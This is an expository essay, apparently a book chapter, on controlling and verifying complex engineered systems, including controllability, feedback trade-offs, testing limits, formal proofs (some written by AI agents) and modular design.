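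The responses also have to reach the right components. In control theory, a system is *controllable* if some choice of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to calculate from a network's interaction pattern the number of separate inputs this takes. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) reviews the method and later work.

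The method applies to linear systems, in which each component changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the others' values and the inputs. It tests for *structural controllability*, meaning that the system is controllable for almost every choice of weights. Engineers therefore need to know which components affect which, but not how strongly.

The calculation starts with a *matching*, a set of links in which no two start at the same component and no two end at the same component. If the network has N components and its largest matching has M links, then

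inputs needed = N − M, or 1 if that is zero

| Five components arranged as | Links in the largest matching | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, each affecting the next | 4 | 1 |
| A one-way ring | 5 | 1 |
| A star, with a hub affecting the other four | 1 | 4 |

In the chain, an input to the first component can steer all the rest. In the star, all the links start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them. Suppose the hub's value is h and two of the outer components follow

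dx/dt = h

dy/dt = 2h

The hub always changes y twice as much as x, so y − 2x stays constant. An input to the hub alone therefore cannot set x and y independently. Controlling the whole star requires one input to the hub and one to each of three outer components.

By this measure, dense and uniform networks are easier to control. In large random networks with many links, the share of components that need their own input falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per component, counting both incoming and outgoing links. Going from 8 links to 12 cuts the share to about a seventh. Networks with a few dominant hubs need more inputs, because each hub resembles the centre of a star. Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to real networks and found that sparse gene networks needed inputs to about 80% of their components, compared with about 10% for dense networks of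 neurons.

This result is compatible with May's criterion, under which more links make a random system less stable, because "easier to control" here means only that fewer inputs are needed. The result also assumes that link strengths are unrelated to each other. If five components all affect each other with equal strength, controlling them takes four inputs, as many as the star needs, because an input to one has the same effect on each of the others.

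### When one input is enough in theory

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) object that the method assumes each component keeps its value until another one changes it. Most real components settle by themselves, as a warm room cools, which counts as a link from the component to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every component, so by the same formula a single input is enough to control any network, even the star, though that input may have to be connected to several components at once.

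In the star, the outer components can now respond differently to the same hub. If one room cools faster than another, a shared heater can change the difference between their temperatures by varying its output over time.

Liu and Barabási reply that this works only if the components settle at different rates. If they all settle at the same rate, the network needs exactly as many inputs as if none settled at all. If there are two rates, the network needs the fewest inputs when half the components settle at each. As with the unequal generators described earlier, differences between components can make a network easier to control but harder to analyse.

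The same five-component star therefore needs four inputs under one assumption and one input under another. Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion from their result, that one input can control any real network, neither reasonable nor practical. They use it to argue that testing for structural controllability answers the wrong question.

A controller may be able to bring a system to a state but not keep it there. To hold several quantities at chosen values, it needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities. One heater might bring five rooms to five chosen temperatures for a moment, but it could not keep them there.

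Systems can also be *almost uncontrollable*. Suppose one heater warms two rooms that are identical except that one loses heat 10% faster. With steady heating, the rooms differ by one degree only when they are 10 and 11 degrees warmer than outside. If the difference in heat loss is 1%, they have to be 100 and 101 degrees warmer. The system passes the mathematical test for controllability in both cases, but in the second the rooms would be too hot to live in.

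### The cost of control

Researchers measure this kind of difficulty with *control energy*, the square of the input added up over time. It need not be physical energy. A larger value means that the controller has to apply stronger inputs or apply them for longer. Control energy also depends heavily on the state the system has to reach. With few inputs, some changes of state may require little control energy while others require far more than any actuator could deliver.

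For the change that requires the most energy, Liu and Barabási report that control energy grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of components and D is the number that receive inputs directly. With 100 components, that factor is about 7 if half of them receive inputs, 22,000 if ten do, and 3 × 10⁴³ if only one does. These figures give the rate of growth, not the energy for any particular system, but they suggest that a large network with a single input is usually controllable in theory but not in practice.

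A controller needs a great deal of energy to make a change quickly. Taking longer reduces the energy needed, but for some changes only up to a point.

A controller can also need a detour to reach a nearby state. For example, a car moving forwards can reach a point one metre behind it, at the same speed, only by stopping, reversing past that point and accelerating forwards again. In linear systems with fewer inputs than state variables, almost every state has nearby states that the controller can reach only by such a detour. Below a certain number of inputs, numerical methods also never found a control signal that worked, even though theory guaranteed that one existed.

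These results are less discouraging for everyday engineering than they look. A grid operator needs to keep frequency and voltage within limits, which is much easier than putting every generator into any chosen state. Engineers also seldom use a minimum-energy input calculated in advance, because it is very sensitive to noise. They generally rely on feedback, which corrects errors as they appear but also has a limit.

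### Bode's integral

A feedback controller usually cannot reduce every disturbance. The American engineer Hendrik Bode found a formula for the trade-off. At each frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of the system's response to a disturbance with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. If S is below 1 the controller suppresses the disturbance, and if S is above 1 it amplifies it. *Bode's sensitivity integral* is

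∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The negative and positive areas have to cancel, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies always amplifies them at others.

This version holds under four conditions:

- The system and the controller are linear, and their properties do not change over time.
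- There is one measured quantity and one input.
- The loop is stable with the controller on, and neither the system nor the controller is unstable by itself.
- At high frequencies, the strength of a signal after one trip round the loop falls at least as fast as 1/ω².

The last condition is usually realistic because motors, valves and sensors respond weakly to very fast signals.

Consider a motor that holds a robot arm at position zero. Let friction slow the arm, and let the motor push it back with a force k times its distance x from zero, so that x″ + x′ = −kx + disturbance. From this equation one can calculate S at any frequency:

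| Strength of the correction, k | Slow disturbance (ω = 0.1) | Worst frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut to 10% | Amplified to 147% |
| 10 | Cut to 1% | Amplified to 335% |

The stronger controller is ten times better against a slow disturbance, such as a steadily growing load. But it more than triples vibrations with a frequency near 3.2 radians per second, or about one every two seconds. An engineer who tested it only with slow loads would see the improvement but miss the larger vibrations.

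The amplification would be too small to notice if the controller could spread it over a wide enough range of frequencies, but the usable range is limited because equipment responds too slowly at high frequencies and engineers' models of it become unreliable there. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band 1 radian per second wide. If it spreads the amplification evenly over a band ten times as wide, disturbances there grow by 26%. If that band is only twice as wide, they more than triple. Delay in the loop narrows the usable range further.

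Controlling an unstable system is harder. The right-hand side of the formula is then π times the sum of the rates at which disturbances would grow without control, rather than zero, so the amplification has to outweigh the suppression. Liu and Barabási use the example of a stick balanced on a palm, which is controllable at any length. With the weight at the top, a one-metre stick falls away from vertical at a rate of about 3.1 per second and a 25-centimetre stick at about 6.3, so the right-hand side is about 10 for the long stick and 20 for the short one. This helps explain why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom, even though both are controllable.

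### Errors that grow along a line of cars

Mild amplification that may not matter in one machine can matter when machines respond to one another. In *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) studied a line of identical automated cars. Each car measures the distance to the car in front and tries to keep it constant at any speed. The cars and their controllers are linear.

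Let T(ω) be the factor by which a spacing error at frequency ω is multiplied from one car to the next. Seiler and colleagues use a relative of Bode's integral, which applies to any such controller that keeps the individual loop stable:

∫₀^∞ ln T(ω)/ω² dω ≥ 0

Cars cannot follow very fast changes, so T is below 1 at high frequencies and its logarithm is negative there. The integral cannot be negative, so T must be above 1 at some lower frequency. Better tuning can reduce this peak above 1 but cannot remove it.

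If the peak is 5%, an error at that frequency is 1.05²⁰ = 2.65 times as large after 20 cars. In an example from Seiler and colleagues, the peak was 21%, for errors that repeat about every seven seconds. After 20 cars, that would multiply an error by 45, turning 20 centimetres into 9 metres. The simulated cars were meant to stay 5 metres apart. Real cars near the back would reach the limits of their engines and brakes or collide.

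Cars can avoid the limit if they have more information. Suppose the lead car broadcasts its position by radio, and each follower gives equal weight to the leader and the car in front. In the same example, the peak falls from 1.21 to 0.605, so errors shrink by at least 39% from each car to the next and almost vanish after 20 cars. The integral no longer applies because each car no longer relies only on its distance to the car in front.

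But the line now depends on a radio network. Seiler and colleagues also found a trade-off in how much weight to give the leader's position. If the followers used only that, no errors would pass from car to car, but a follower would not react when the car just ahead slowed unexpectedly.

Each car can watch the car behind as well as the one in front without a radio, but this does not solve the problem in general. Seiler and colleagues prove that when controllers treat both neighbours equally and do not accumulate past errors, the effect of constant disturbances on a line of N cars can grow at least as fast as √N. They leave open whether controllers that accumulate past errors would avoid the problem.

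A simpler solution is to let the distance grow with speed, as the cruise control systems described earlier do. This can work without radio if the gap is long enough for the cars' response times, but it uses much more road. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 1.8 seconds is 54 metres, about eleven times the spacing in the simulation. Aircraft that fly in formation to save fuel cannot do this if the saving depends on holding a fixed position.

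### Robust yet fragile

The radio is an example of a general pattern. A simple system may work well under ideal conditions, but engineers add sensors, backups and controllers to protect it from known disturbances. These additions can break or respond badly to conditions nobody planned for, so engineers add more parts. In Amazon's 2025 outage, for instance, automatic health checks meant to remove faulty equipment kept removing healthy equipment.

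Jean Carlson, David Alderson and John Doyle argue that this process explains much of the complexity of advanced technology. In their view, engineers add complexity mainly to make systems more robust, but it also makes them fragile in new ways. They call the resulting systems "robust yet fragile". Such a system withstands the disturbances its designers anticipated but may fail badly because of an unanticipated one or a small design flaw.

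Carlson and Doyle turned part of this argument into a mathematical theory in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. The standard example is a forest whose owner has to decide where to clear firebreaks. In a one-dimensional version, the forest is a strip 120 kilometres long, and the owner can afford 19 firebreaks, which divide it into 20 stretches. A spark burns the whole stretch it lands in and nothing else. The western half gets 90% of the sparks.

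If the owner divides the western half into a stretches and the eastern half into b, the average fire burns

0.9 × 60/a + 0.1 × 60/b kilometres

This is lowest when a/b is the square root of 0.9/0.1, which is 3. The best plan therefore has 15 short stretches in the west and 5 long ones in the east.

| Plan | Fire in the west | Fire in the east | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks reversed |
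|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 10 west, 10 east | 6 km | 6 km | 6 km | 6 km |
| Lowest average: 15 west, 5 east | 4 km | 12 km | 4.8 km | 11.2 km |
| Large fires count extra: 13 west, 7 east | 4.6 km | 8.6 km | 5.0 km | 8.2 km |

The optimised plan reduces the average fire by a fifth. But if the pattern of sparks reverses, perhaps because someone builds a campsite in the east, the average fire is almost twice as large as under the equal plan. The optimised plan relies on what the owner knows about the sparks, so it performs badly when that knowledge is wrong.

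Optimisation can also produce a power law. With many regions instead of two, the best length for a stretch is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the number of sparks per kilometre. If p falls exponentially from west to east, and each stretch is short enough for p to be nearly constant within it, the chance of a fire at least L kilometres long falls roughly as 1/L². The sparks need not follow a power law. Very large fires are unusually common because the owner has left the longest stretches where sparks are rarest.

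An owner who is more afraid of large fires can choose the last plan in the table, which minimises the average square of the length burned, so a fire twice as long counts four times as much. This plan reduces the largest fire from 12 to 8.6 kilometres but raises the average from 4.8 to 5.0. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves a more general version of the forest model and similarly reports that adding risk aversion breaks the power law and makes disastrous fires much rarer. Designers can therefore choose how much of this kind of fragility to accept.

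The model supports only part of the claim about complexity. The fragility comes from tuning a fixed number of firebreaks to a particular pattern of sparks, not from the number of firebreaks. With 40 stretches instead of 20, the extra firebreaks make the forest more robust to both patterns of sparks. The best plan then gives an average fire of 2.4 kilometres, or 5.6 if the sparks reverse, and both are smaller than the 6 kilometres of the simpler equal plan. But real sensors and controllers fail or interfere with one another, and the model's firebreaks never do, so the model leaves out the argument's other source of fragility.

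### Designed or self-organised

*Self-organised criticality* is a rival explanation for power laws that requires no designer. In a simple model of a forest, trees sprout at random and lightning burns whole groups of touching trees. While the forest is sparse, fires stay small and the trees spread. As the groups join up, fires get larger and clear more trees. The forest may then hover near the density at which a fire can just spread across it. In the branching model described earlier, this corresponds to λ moving close to 1 by itself.

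The two theories imply different landscapes. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) contrasts the uneven firebreaks of a designed forest with the homogeneous landscape of a self-organised one. A designed forest can also hold more trees because its firebreaks let it stay well above the critical density.

According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the theories differ mainly in how they explain large and possibly catastrophic events. In a self-organised forest, a huge fire starts the same way as a small one and happens to keep spreading. In a designed forest, it probably starts where the owner expected few sparks, or where a firebreak is missing. Thinning the trees everywhere would help with the first kind of fire. For the second, checking the owner's assumptions and inspecting the firebreaks would make more sense.

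As with blackouts, a record of event sizes might not show which theory applies, so examining the system's structure would be more informative. Moving the firebreaks to random places should make a designed forest much worse, whereas rearranging a self-organised forest at random should change little on average. Power grids and computer networks contain a lot of deliberate structure, so highly optimized tolerance seems the better starting point for them.

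Its assumption of a single designer is less realistic. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* models many players who each make their own decisions, as if every plot in the forest had a different owner. One owner may then leave out a firebreak that would mostly protect the neighbours. This is closer to a stock market, or to a grid whose operators each answer to their own customers.

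## Why testing and proof fall behind as systems grow

A system that withstands every condition its designers expected may fail in one they overlooked. Engineers look for such conditions before a system goes into use, mostly by testing and occasionally by proving mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. Both methods become harder as a system grows, because the number of possible states grows much faster than the number of components.

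### Too many combinations

Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ possible combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years, and a twenty-first component would raise that to about thirty million. Engineers call this growth in combinations *state explosion*.

Testers can skip most of the combinations if they know which components interact. If none of the 20 affects any other, ten tests are enough, because each test can put every component in a new state. If the components form two unconnected groups of ten, each group has 10¹⁰ combinations, and testing both groups at the same time would take about three hours.

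Even when all the components interact, each failure may depend on only a few of them. For example, a pipe might burst whenever a certain pump is at full speed and a certain valve is closed, whatever the other 18 components are doing. Each test covers one setting of each of the 190 pairs of components, so even random tests soon cover every setting of every pair. In the table, "enough" tests means enough to give at least a 99% chance of covering all the settings.

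| Components that must be in particular states to cause a failure | Settings to cover | Random tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 19,000 |
| 4 | 48 million | 225,000 |
| All 20 | 10²⁰ | More than 10²⁰ |

A tester who assumes that failures involve at most two components would run 1,500 tests. Those tests have about a 14% chance of triggering a failure that requires four components to be in particular states. If they miss it, the tester can't tell from the results that the assumption was wrong.

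Testers of physical structures can skip intermediate values, because a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity and fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A signed 16-bit number, like the one in Ariane 5's guidance software, can hold 32,767 but not 32,768, so a successful test with 32,767 doesn't show that 32,768 will work.

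The order of events matters too. Even a single-component program that accepts ten different commands has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 commands.

### What a long test can show

Engineers can run a system the way its users would and count the failures, instead of trying every combination. Like Weaver's statistics for billiard balls, this estimates an average without following every case. The testing time required depends on how rare failures have to be, not on the number of states.

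Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 5% gives

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n per hour. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of that length would finish without a failure.

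A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that test conditions match real use and that somebody notices every failure.

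The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Growth makes testing harder partly by adding critical components. If a system fails whenever any of its 100 critical components does, each component has to be about 100 times as reliable as the whole, and needs a test 100 times as long.

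Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* extrapolates from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

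Progress in testing slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix may also introduce a new bug, so a strict tester has to start counting hours of operation again. Large systems that engineers update often may never accumulate many hours in one version.

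Backups don't remove the problem, because engineers must still know how often the main system and its backup fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure.

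Systems that act rarely are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years if a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They add that real tests of slow systems usually take much longer, partly because somebody has to check each answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

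### The reply from aviation

Airliners seem to contradict this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new designs before they carry passengers, and service records have mostly confirmed its reliability estimates. Downer (2017) tries to explain how this is possible in *The Aviation Paradox*.

Officially, the FAA tests individual parts and then calculates how reliable they are in combination. Downer doubts that this could work by itself, because nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use closely enough. For instance, engineers fire freshly killed birds into running engines, but still argue about which birds to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

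In Downer's account, regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost 70 years, and they waited to adopt electronic flight controls and new composite materials until military aircraft had used both for decades. They also learn from accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows concentrated stress, a problem that earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Such lessons are useful only as long as new designs remain similar to earlier ones.

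If Downer is right, the method does not carry over to new kinds of design. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. One crashed, which Downer says made Concorde an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. But that uncertainty supports Downer's main point, because 27 years of service were not enough to establish how safe Concorde was.

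Nuclear reactors have the same problem. The world had about 400 in 2011, and their designs varied much more than those of airliners. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined operating hours would be about a tenth of those needed to confirm the reliability that regulators require.

Similarity to a tested design is weaker evidence that a new one will work for software than for wings. A slightly thicker wing will probably behave much like the old one, but changing one line of a program can alter everything it does. Even unchanged software can fail in new surroundings, as a routine from the Ariane 4 rocket did on Ariane 5.

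### How a proof avoids the combinations

A proof can cover an enormous number of states without checking each one. Suppose the 20 components are machines with ten settings each, and their power supply can run only three at once. A machine must take one of three keys from a rack before it starts, and it returns the key when it stops.

At first, all the machines are off and the rack holds three keys. Starting a machine takes one key off the rack, and stopping one puts a key back. The number of keys on the rack plus the number of machines running is therefore always three, so no more than three machines can run at once. This argument has only two cases, starting and stopping, but it covers every combination of machines being on or off and every order of starting and stopping them.

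The sum of keys and running machines is an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. Finding a useful invariant is the hard part. For large programs, engineers use *formal verification*. They describe the program's behaviour and the desired property in a mathematical language, and a separate program checks every step of the proof that the property holds.

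### Questions that no general method can answer

The 20 machines have a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle answer any question about them by checking every state. Systems that mix software with physical motion are harder to check because they can have infinitely many states. A thermostat, for example, is either on or off, but temperature varies continuously.

In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues studied when a computer can always decide whether a system that combines switching with continuous change will ever reach an unsafe state. They found a method that works if every physical quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits, independently of the others, and is reset to a value within a known range whenever those limits change. A heated room does not meet the last condition, because its temperature is not reset when the heater switches off. One room is easy to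 check by hand, but no method always works for slightly more general kinds of system. For example, adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and resume, to a system of ordinary clocks is enough to make the question undecidable.

Such a system can imitate a computer with unlimited memory by storing information in the exact times on its clocks. Deciding whether it ever reaches a particular state would mean deciding whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

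Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that a similar limit applies to stability. No method can decide, for every pair of linear modes, whether some pattern of switching between them makes a system's values grow without limit. One pair that is easy to analyse acts on two quantities, x and y. In each step, mode A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero, while mode B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. Either mode on its own brings both quantities to zero within two steps. But if x starts at 1 and y at 0, alternating between the modes, starting with B, gives a nonzero value of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on.

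These results rule out a method that works for every system, but they do not show that any particular aircraft is impossible to verify. The proof about clocks also relies on exact values, which real devices do not have. In practice, engineers often calculate a range slightly wider than the one a system can reach. If everything in the wider range is safe, so is the system, but if part of it is unsafe, they have to refine the calculation or accept that they do not know whether the system is safe.

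### Proof by parts

Engineers can also divide a proof among the components. They give each component a *contract*, which states what must be true of that component and what its proof can assume about the others. In the example with the keys, the rack must start with no more than three keys, and each machine must run only while it holds a key. Engineers then need 20 short proofs about the machines, plus one showing that the contracts together protect the power supply. If they replace a machine, they only have to redo its proof.

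A proof built from components' contracts works only if the contracts cover every interaction that matters. If heat from one machine could start its neighbour and the contracts left this out, both the neighbour's guarantee and the overall proof would fail.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues used AI agents to prove memory safety for parts of a data compression library. The agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions on one decoding function, but humans kept control of the models and contracts. The guarantee holds only if other code respects those contracts.

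### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The operating system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Extending the guarantees to other processors takes more work. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished showing that seL4 prevents unauthorised information leaks between applications on 64-bit Arm processors. It had proved two years earlier that the kernel behaves as specified on those processors.

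Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make proofs much cheaper and that its mistakes would matter little, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

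The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random data into a library to see if it crashes. Claude had to prove that a test would never fail on any data. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that each of 239 compiled tests ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed checks. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

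The guarantee applies to programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work, and where it had to fix one, the proof covers the repaired version. Anyone relying on a proof still has to trust the checker, the model of the computer, and the statement that Claude proved.

Lim and colleagues object that the statement being proved is often too narrow. They wrote a small example library that reads data in chunks, and a fuzz test that opens a file, reads once and closes it. A valid proof could establish that this test can never crash, but it would not cover a bug that ordinary use triggers. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end.

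Researchers have proposed replacing fuzz tests with programs that can call a library's functions in any permitted order, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. The proofs would be harder because they must cover sequences of calls of any length, and the researchers have left them as a challenge for others. Some existing fuzz tests check for more than crashes, for example by testing whether compressing and then decompressing a file restores the original.

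In their view, the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. This seems right for conventional software. AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, so code size is less of an obstacle than it was. But someone still has to specify what the system should do in every permitted situation, and that gets harder as components interact in more ways.

### The model and the machine

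A proof is always about a mathematical description of a system, and someone has to show that the description matches the real system. In the key example, the proof does not rule out a copied key, a switch that jams on, or a power supply too weak for three machines.

For software, engineers can make this gap quite small. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the program that runs most Python code into a language for proofs. So far, 4,071 copies have passed review, covering about 16% of the program. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, so the evidence that the copy matches the original still comes from testing. Proving properties of the compiled program itself, as Claude did, requires no copy. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip,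 2026) reports such a proof for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V processors but harder to model.

Physical surroundings are harder to describe than processors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) discusses a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, including where the gripper touches the debris and how much force it applies. They combined proofs about the software with simulations and tests on a physical arm. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

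The engineers also used monitors, programs that check the requirements while the system runs, and these detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. A monitor can catch a false assumption that a proof relied on, but only once the system is running, so the system also needs a safe way to respond. Farrell and colleagues describe another team's work on a mine-inspection drone that can retrace its path and land if it loses its signal, but an airliner over an ocean has fewer options.

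## How modular design contains complexity

Proving properties of a system part by part is easier when the system has high *modularity*, meaning that its components interact strongly within each part, or module, and weakly across modules. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why such systems are easier to analyse and why they may also be easier to build.

### Rooms and cubicles

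Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Fairly good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles at 26 °C and 18 °C, and the next room has two at 16 °C and 12 °C. After several hours, heat has crossed the partitions, so the first room is at about 22 °C throughout and the second at about 14 °C. After several days, heat has also crossed the wall between the rooms, and the whole building is close to 18 °C.

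Simon called a system like this *nearly decomposable*. Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, each part depends on the others only through an overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature in this example. An engineer can forecast the next hour in one room without measuring the other room. A forecast for the next few days has to include both rooms but needs only one thermometer in each, because it no longer matters which cubicle started out warmer.

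Modular design also reduces the number of interactions to study. A hundred cubicles have 4,950 possible pairs. If they are grouped into ten rooms of ten, an engineer can study the 45 pairs of cubicles inside each room and the 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 pairs in total.

The method works only if each room settles before other rooms start to affect it, which would not happen if the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions inside them. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought such systems were common in nature.

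### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for modules is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, they have to put down whatever they are assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies of ten steps each.

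If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step, the chance of finishing an assembly of n steps is 0.99ⁿ. Hora finishes a ten-step assembly nine times in ten, whereas Tempus finishes a watch about four times in 100,000.

Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the correct figure is about half that. On average, finishing an assembly of n steps takes

(1/0.99ⁿ − 1)/0.01 steps

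including those lost to interruptions. This comes to about 10.6 for ten steps and 2.3 million for 1,000. Simon allowed five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is about right for an interrupted one, but most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
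|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

Without interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to join the groups as well as make them. Modules are worth the extra work only if something is likely to go wrong.

Simon made a similar point about searching, using the example of a safe with ten dials that have 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Testing one module at a time can similarly reduce the number of tests engineers need, provided that a module's correct behaviour does not depend on what the others are doing.

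### What keeps modules apart

Engineers use several devices to limit how modules affect one another. An *interface* is an agreed boundary that specifies what can pass between two modules. A wall socket, for example, supplies a known voltage through holes of a known shape, so a heater's designer does not need to know about the power station. A *protocol* is a set of rules that many modules use to interact. A *buffer* is a store between modules, such as a hot-water tank that lets people shower while the boiler is off. A *circuit breaker* cuts a link when the flow through it gets too large.

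| Device | Effect on technical complexity | Effect on structural complexity | Effect on dynamic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Hides the details inside each module | Limits links to the agreed ones | Lets engineers replace one module at a time |
| Protocol | Replaces many kinds of interface with one | Makes new links easy, so they may multiply | Stays the same while modules change |
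| Buffer | Adds a component | Loosens a link | Absorbs short disturbances but adds delay |
| Circuit breaker | Adds a component | Cuts a link in an emergency | Stops some cascades but may shift load elsewhere |

Buffers and circuit breakers can backfire, as in the earlier examples, where a long queue kept a server overloaded and disconnecting one power line overloaded the others. To size a buffer or set a breaker's limit correctly, an engineer has to know something about the rest of the system, which modules were supposed to make unnecessary.

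### Rules that free the parts

Alderson and Doyle argue that in systems such as the Internet, the protocols are more fundamental than the modules. They borrow the phrase "constraints that deconstrain" from the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner. A good protocol restricts every module in a few respects, which leaves designers free to change almost everything else.

The Internet's protocols form layers, and each layer uses the one below and hides that layer's details from the one above. Applications such as web browsers are at the top and hardware is at the bottom. In between, the Internet Protocol (IP) controls the routes that packets of data take, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) adjusts how fast applications send data and resends lost packets. An application that follows TCP can therefore run on any hardware that follows IP. With 50 applications and 20 kinds of hardware,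 engineers have to make 70 products follow the protocols rather than make 1,000 combinations work.

Protocols may help engineers control a system more than they help them predict it. The makers of the Boeing 777 airliner had a complete parts list and knew every connection before assembly. Nobody has such a list for the Internet, because anyone can add a device that follows its protocols. TCP can still manage the traffic because it responds to current conditions, without a forecast of who will connect.

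The same protocols make the Internet fragile in other ways. It can survive the loss of many components, but a small change that violates a core protocol can be disastrous, and an attacker can exploit an interface that everyone uses. Layers also hide problems, so several may accumulate without visible effect before the system fails. Replacing a core protocol is nearly impossible because so much depends on it.

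### What dividing a system changes

Dividing a system into modules on paper does not change its total complexity. In *Integrative Complexity*, Sinha, Suh and de Weck (2018) measured how the division distributes that complexity. They used the structural complexity formula described earlier to score the whole system and then each module as if it stood alone. Subtracting the module scores from the score for the whole system gives the *integrative complexity*, which is left for whoever joins the modules together.

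One of the six systems studied was a train undercarriage with 149 components. When it was divided into 19 modules, 32% of the complexity from links was integrative. A different division into 11 modules lowered that share to 11%. Modularity and integrative complexity were also closely related in the other five systems, which included printers and jet engines. This is not surprising, because both measures depend on how many links cross module boundaries.

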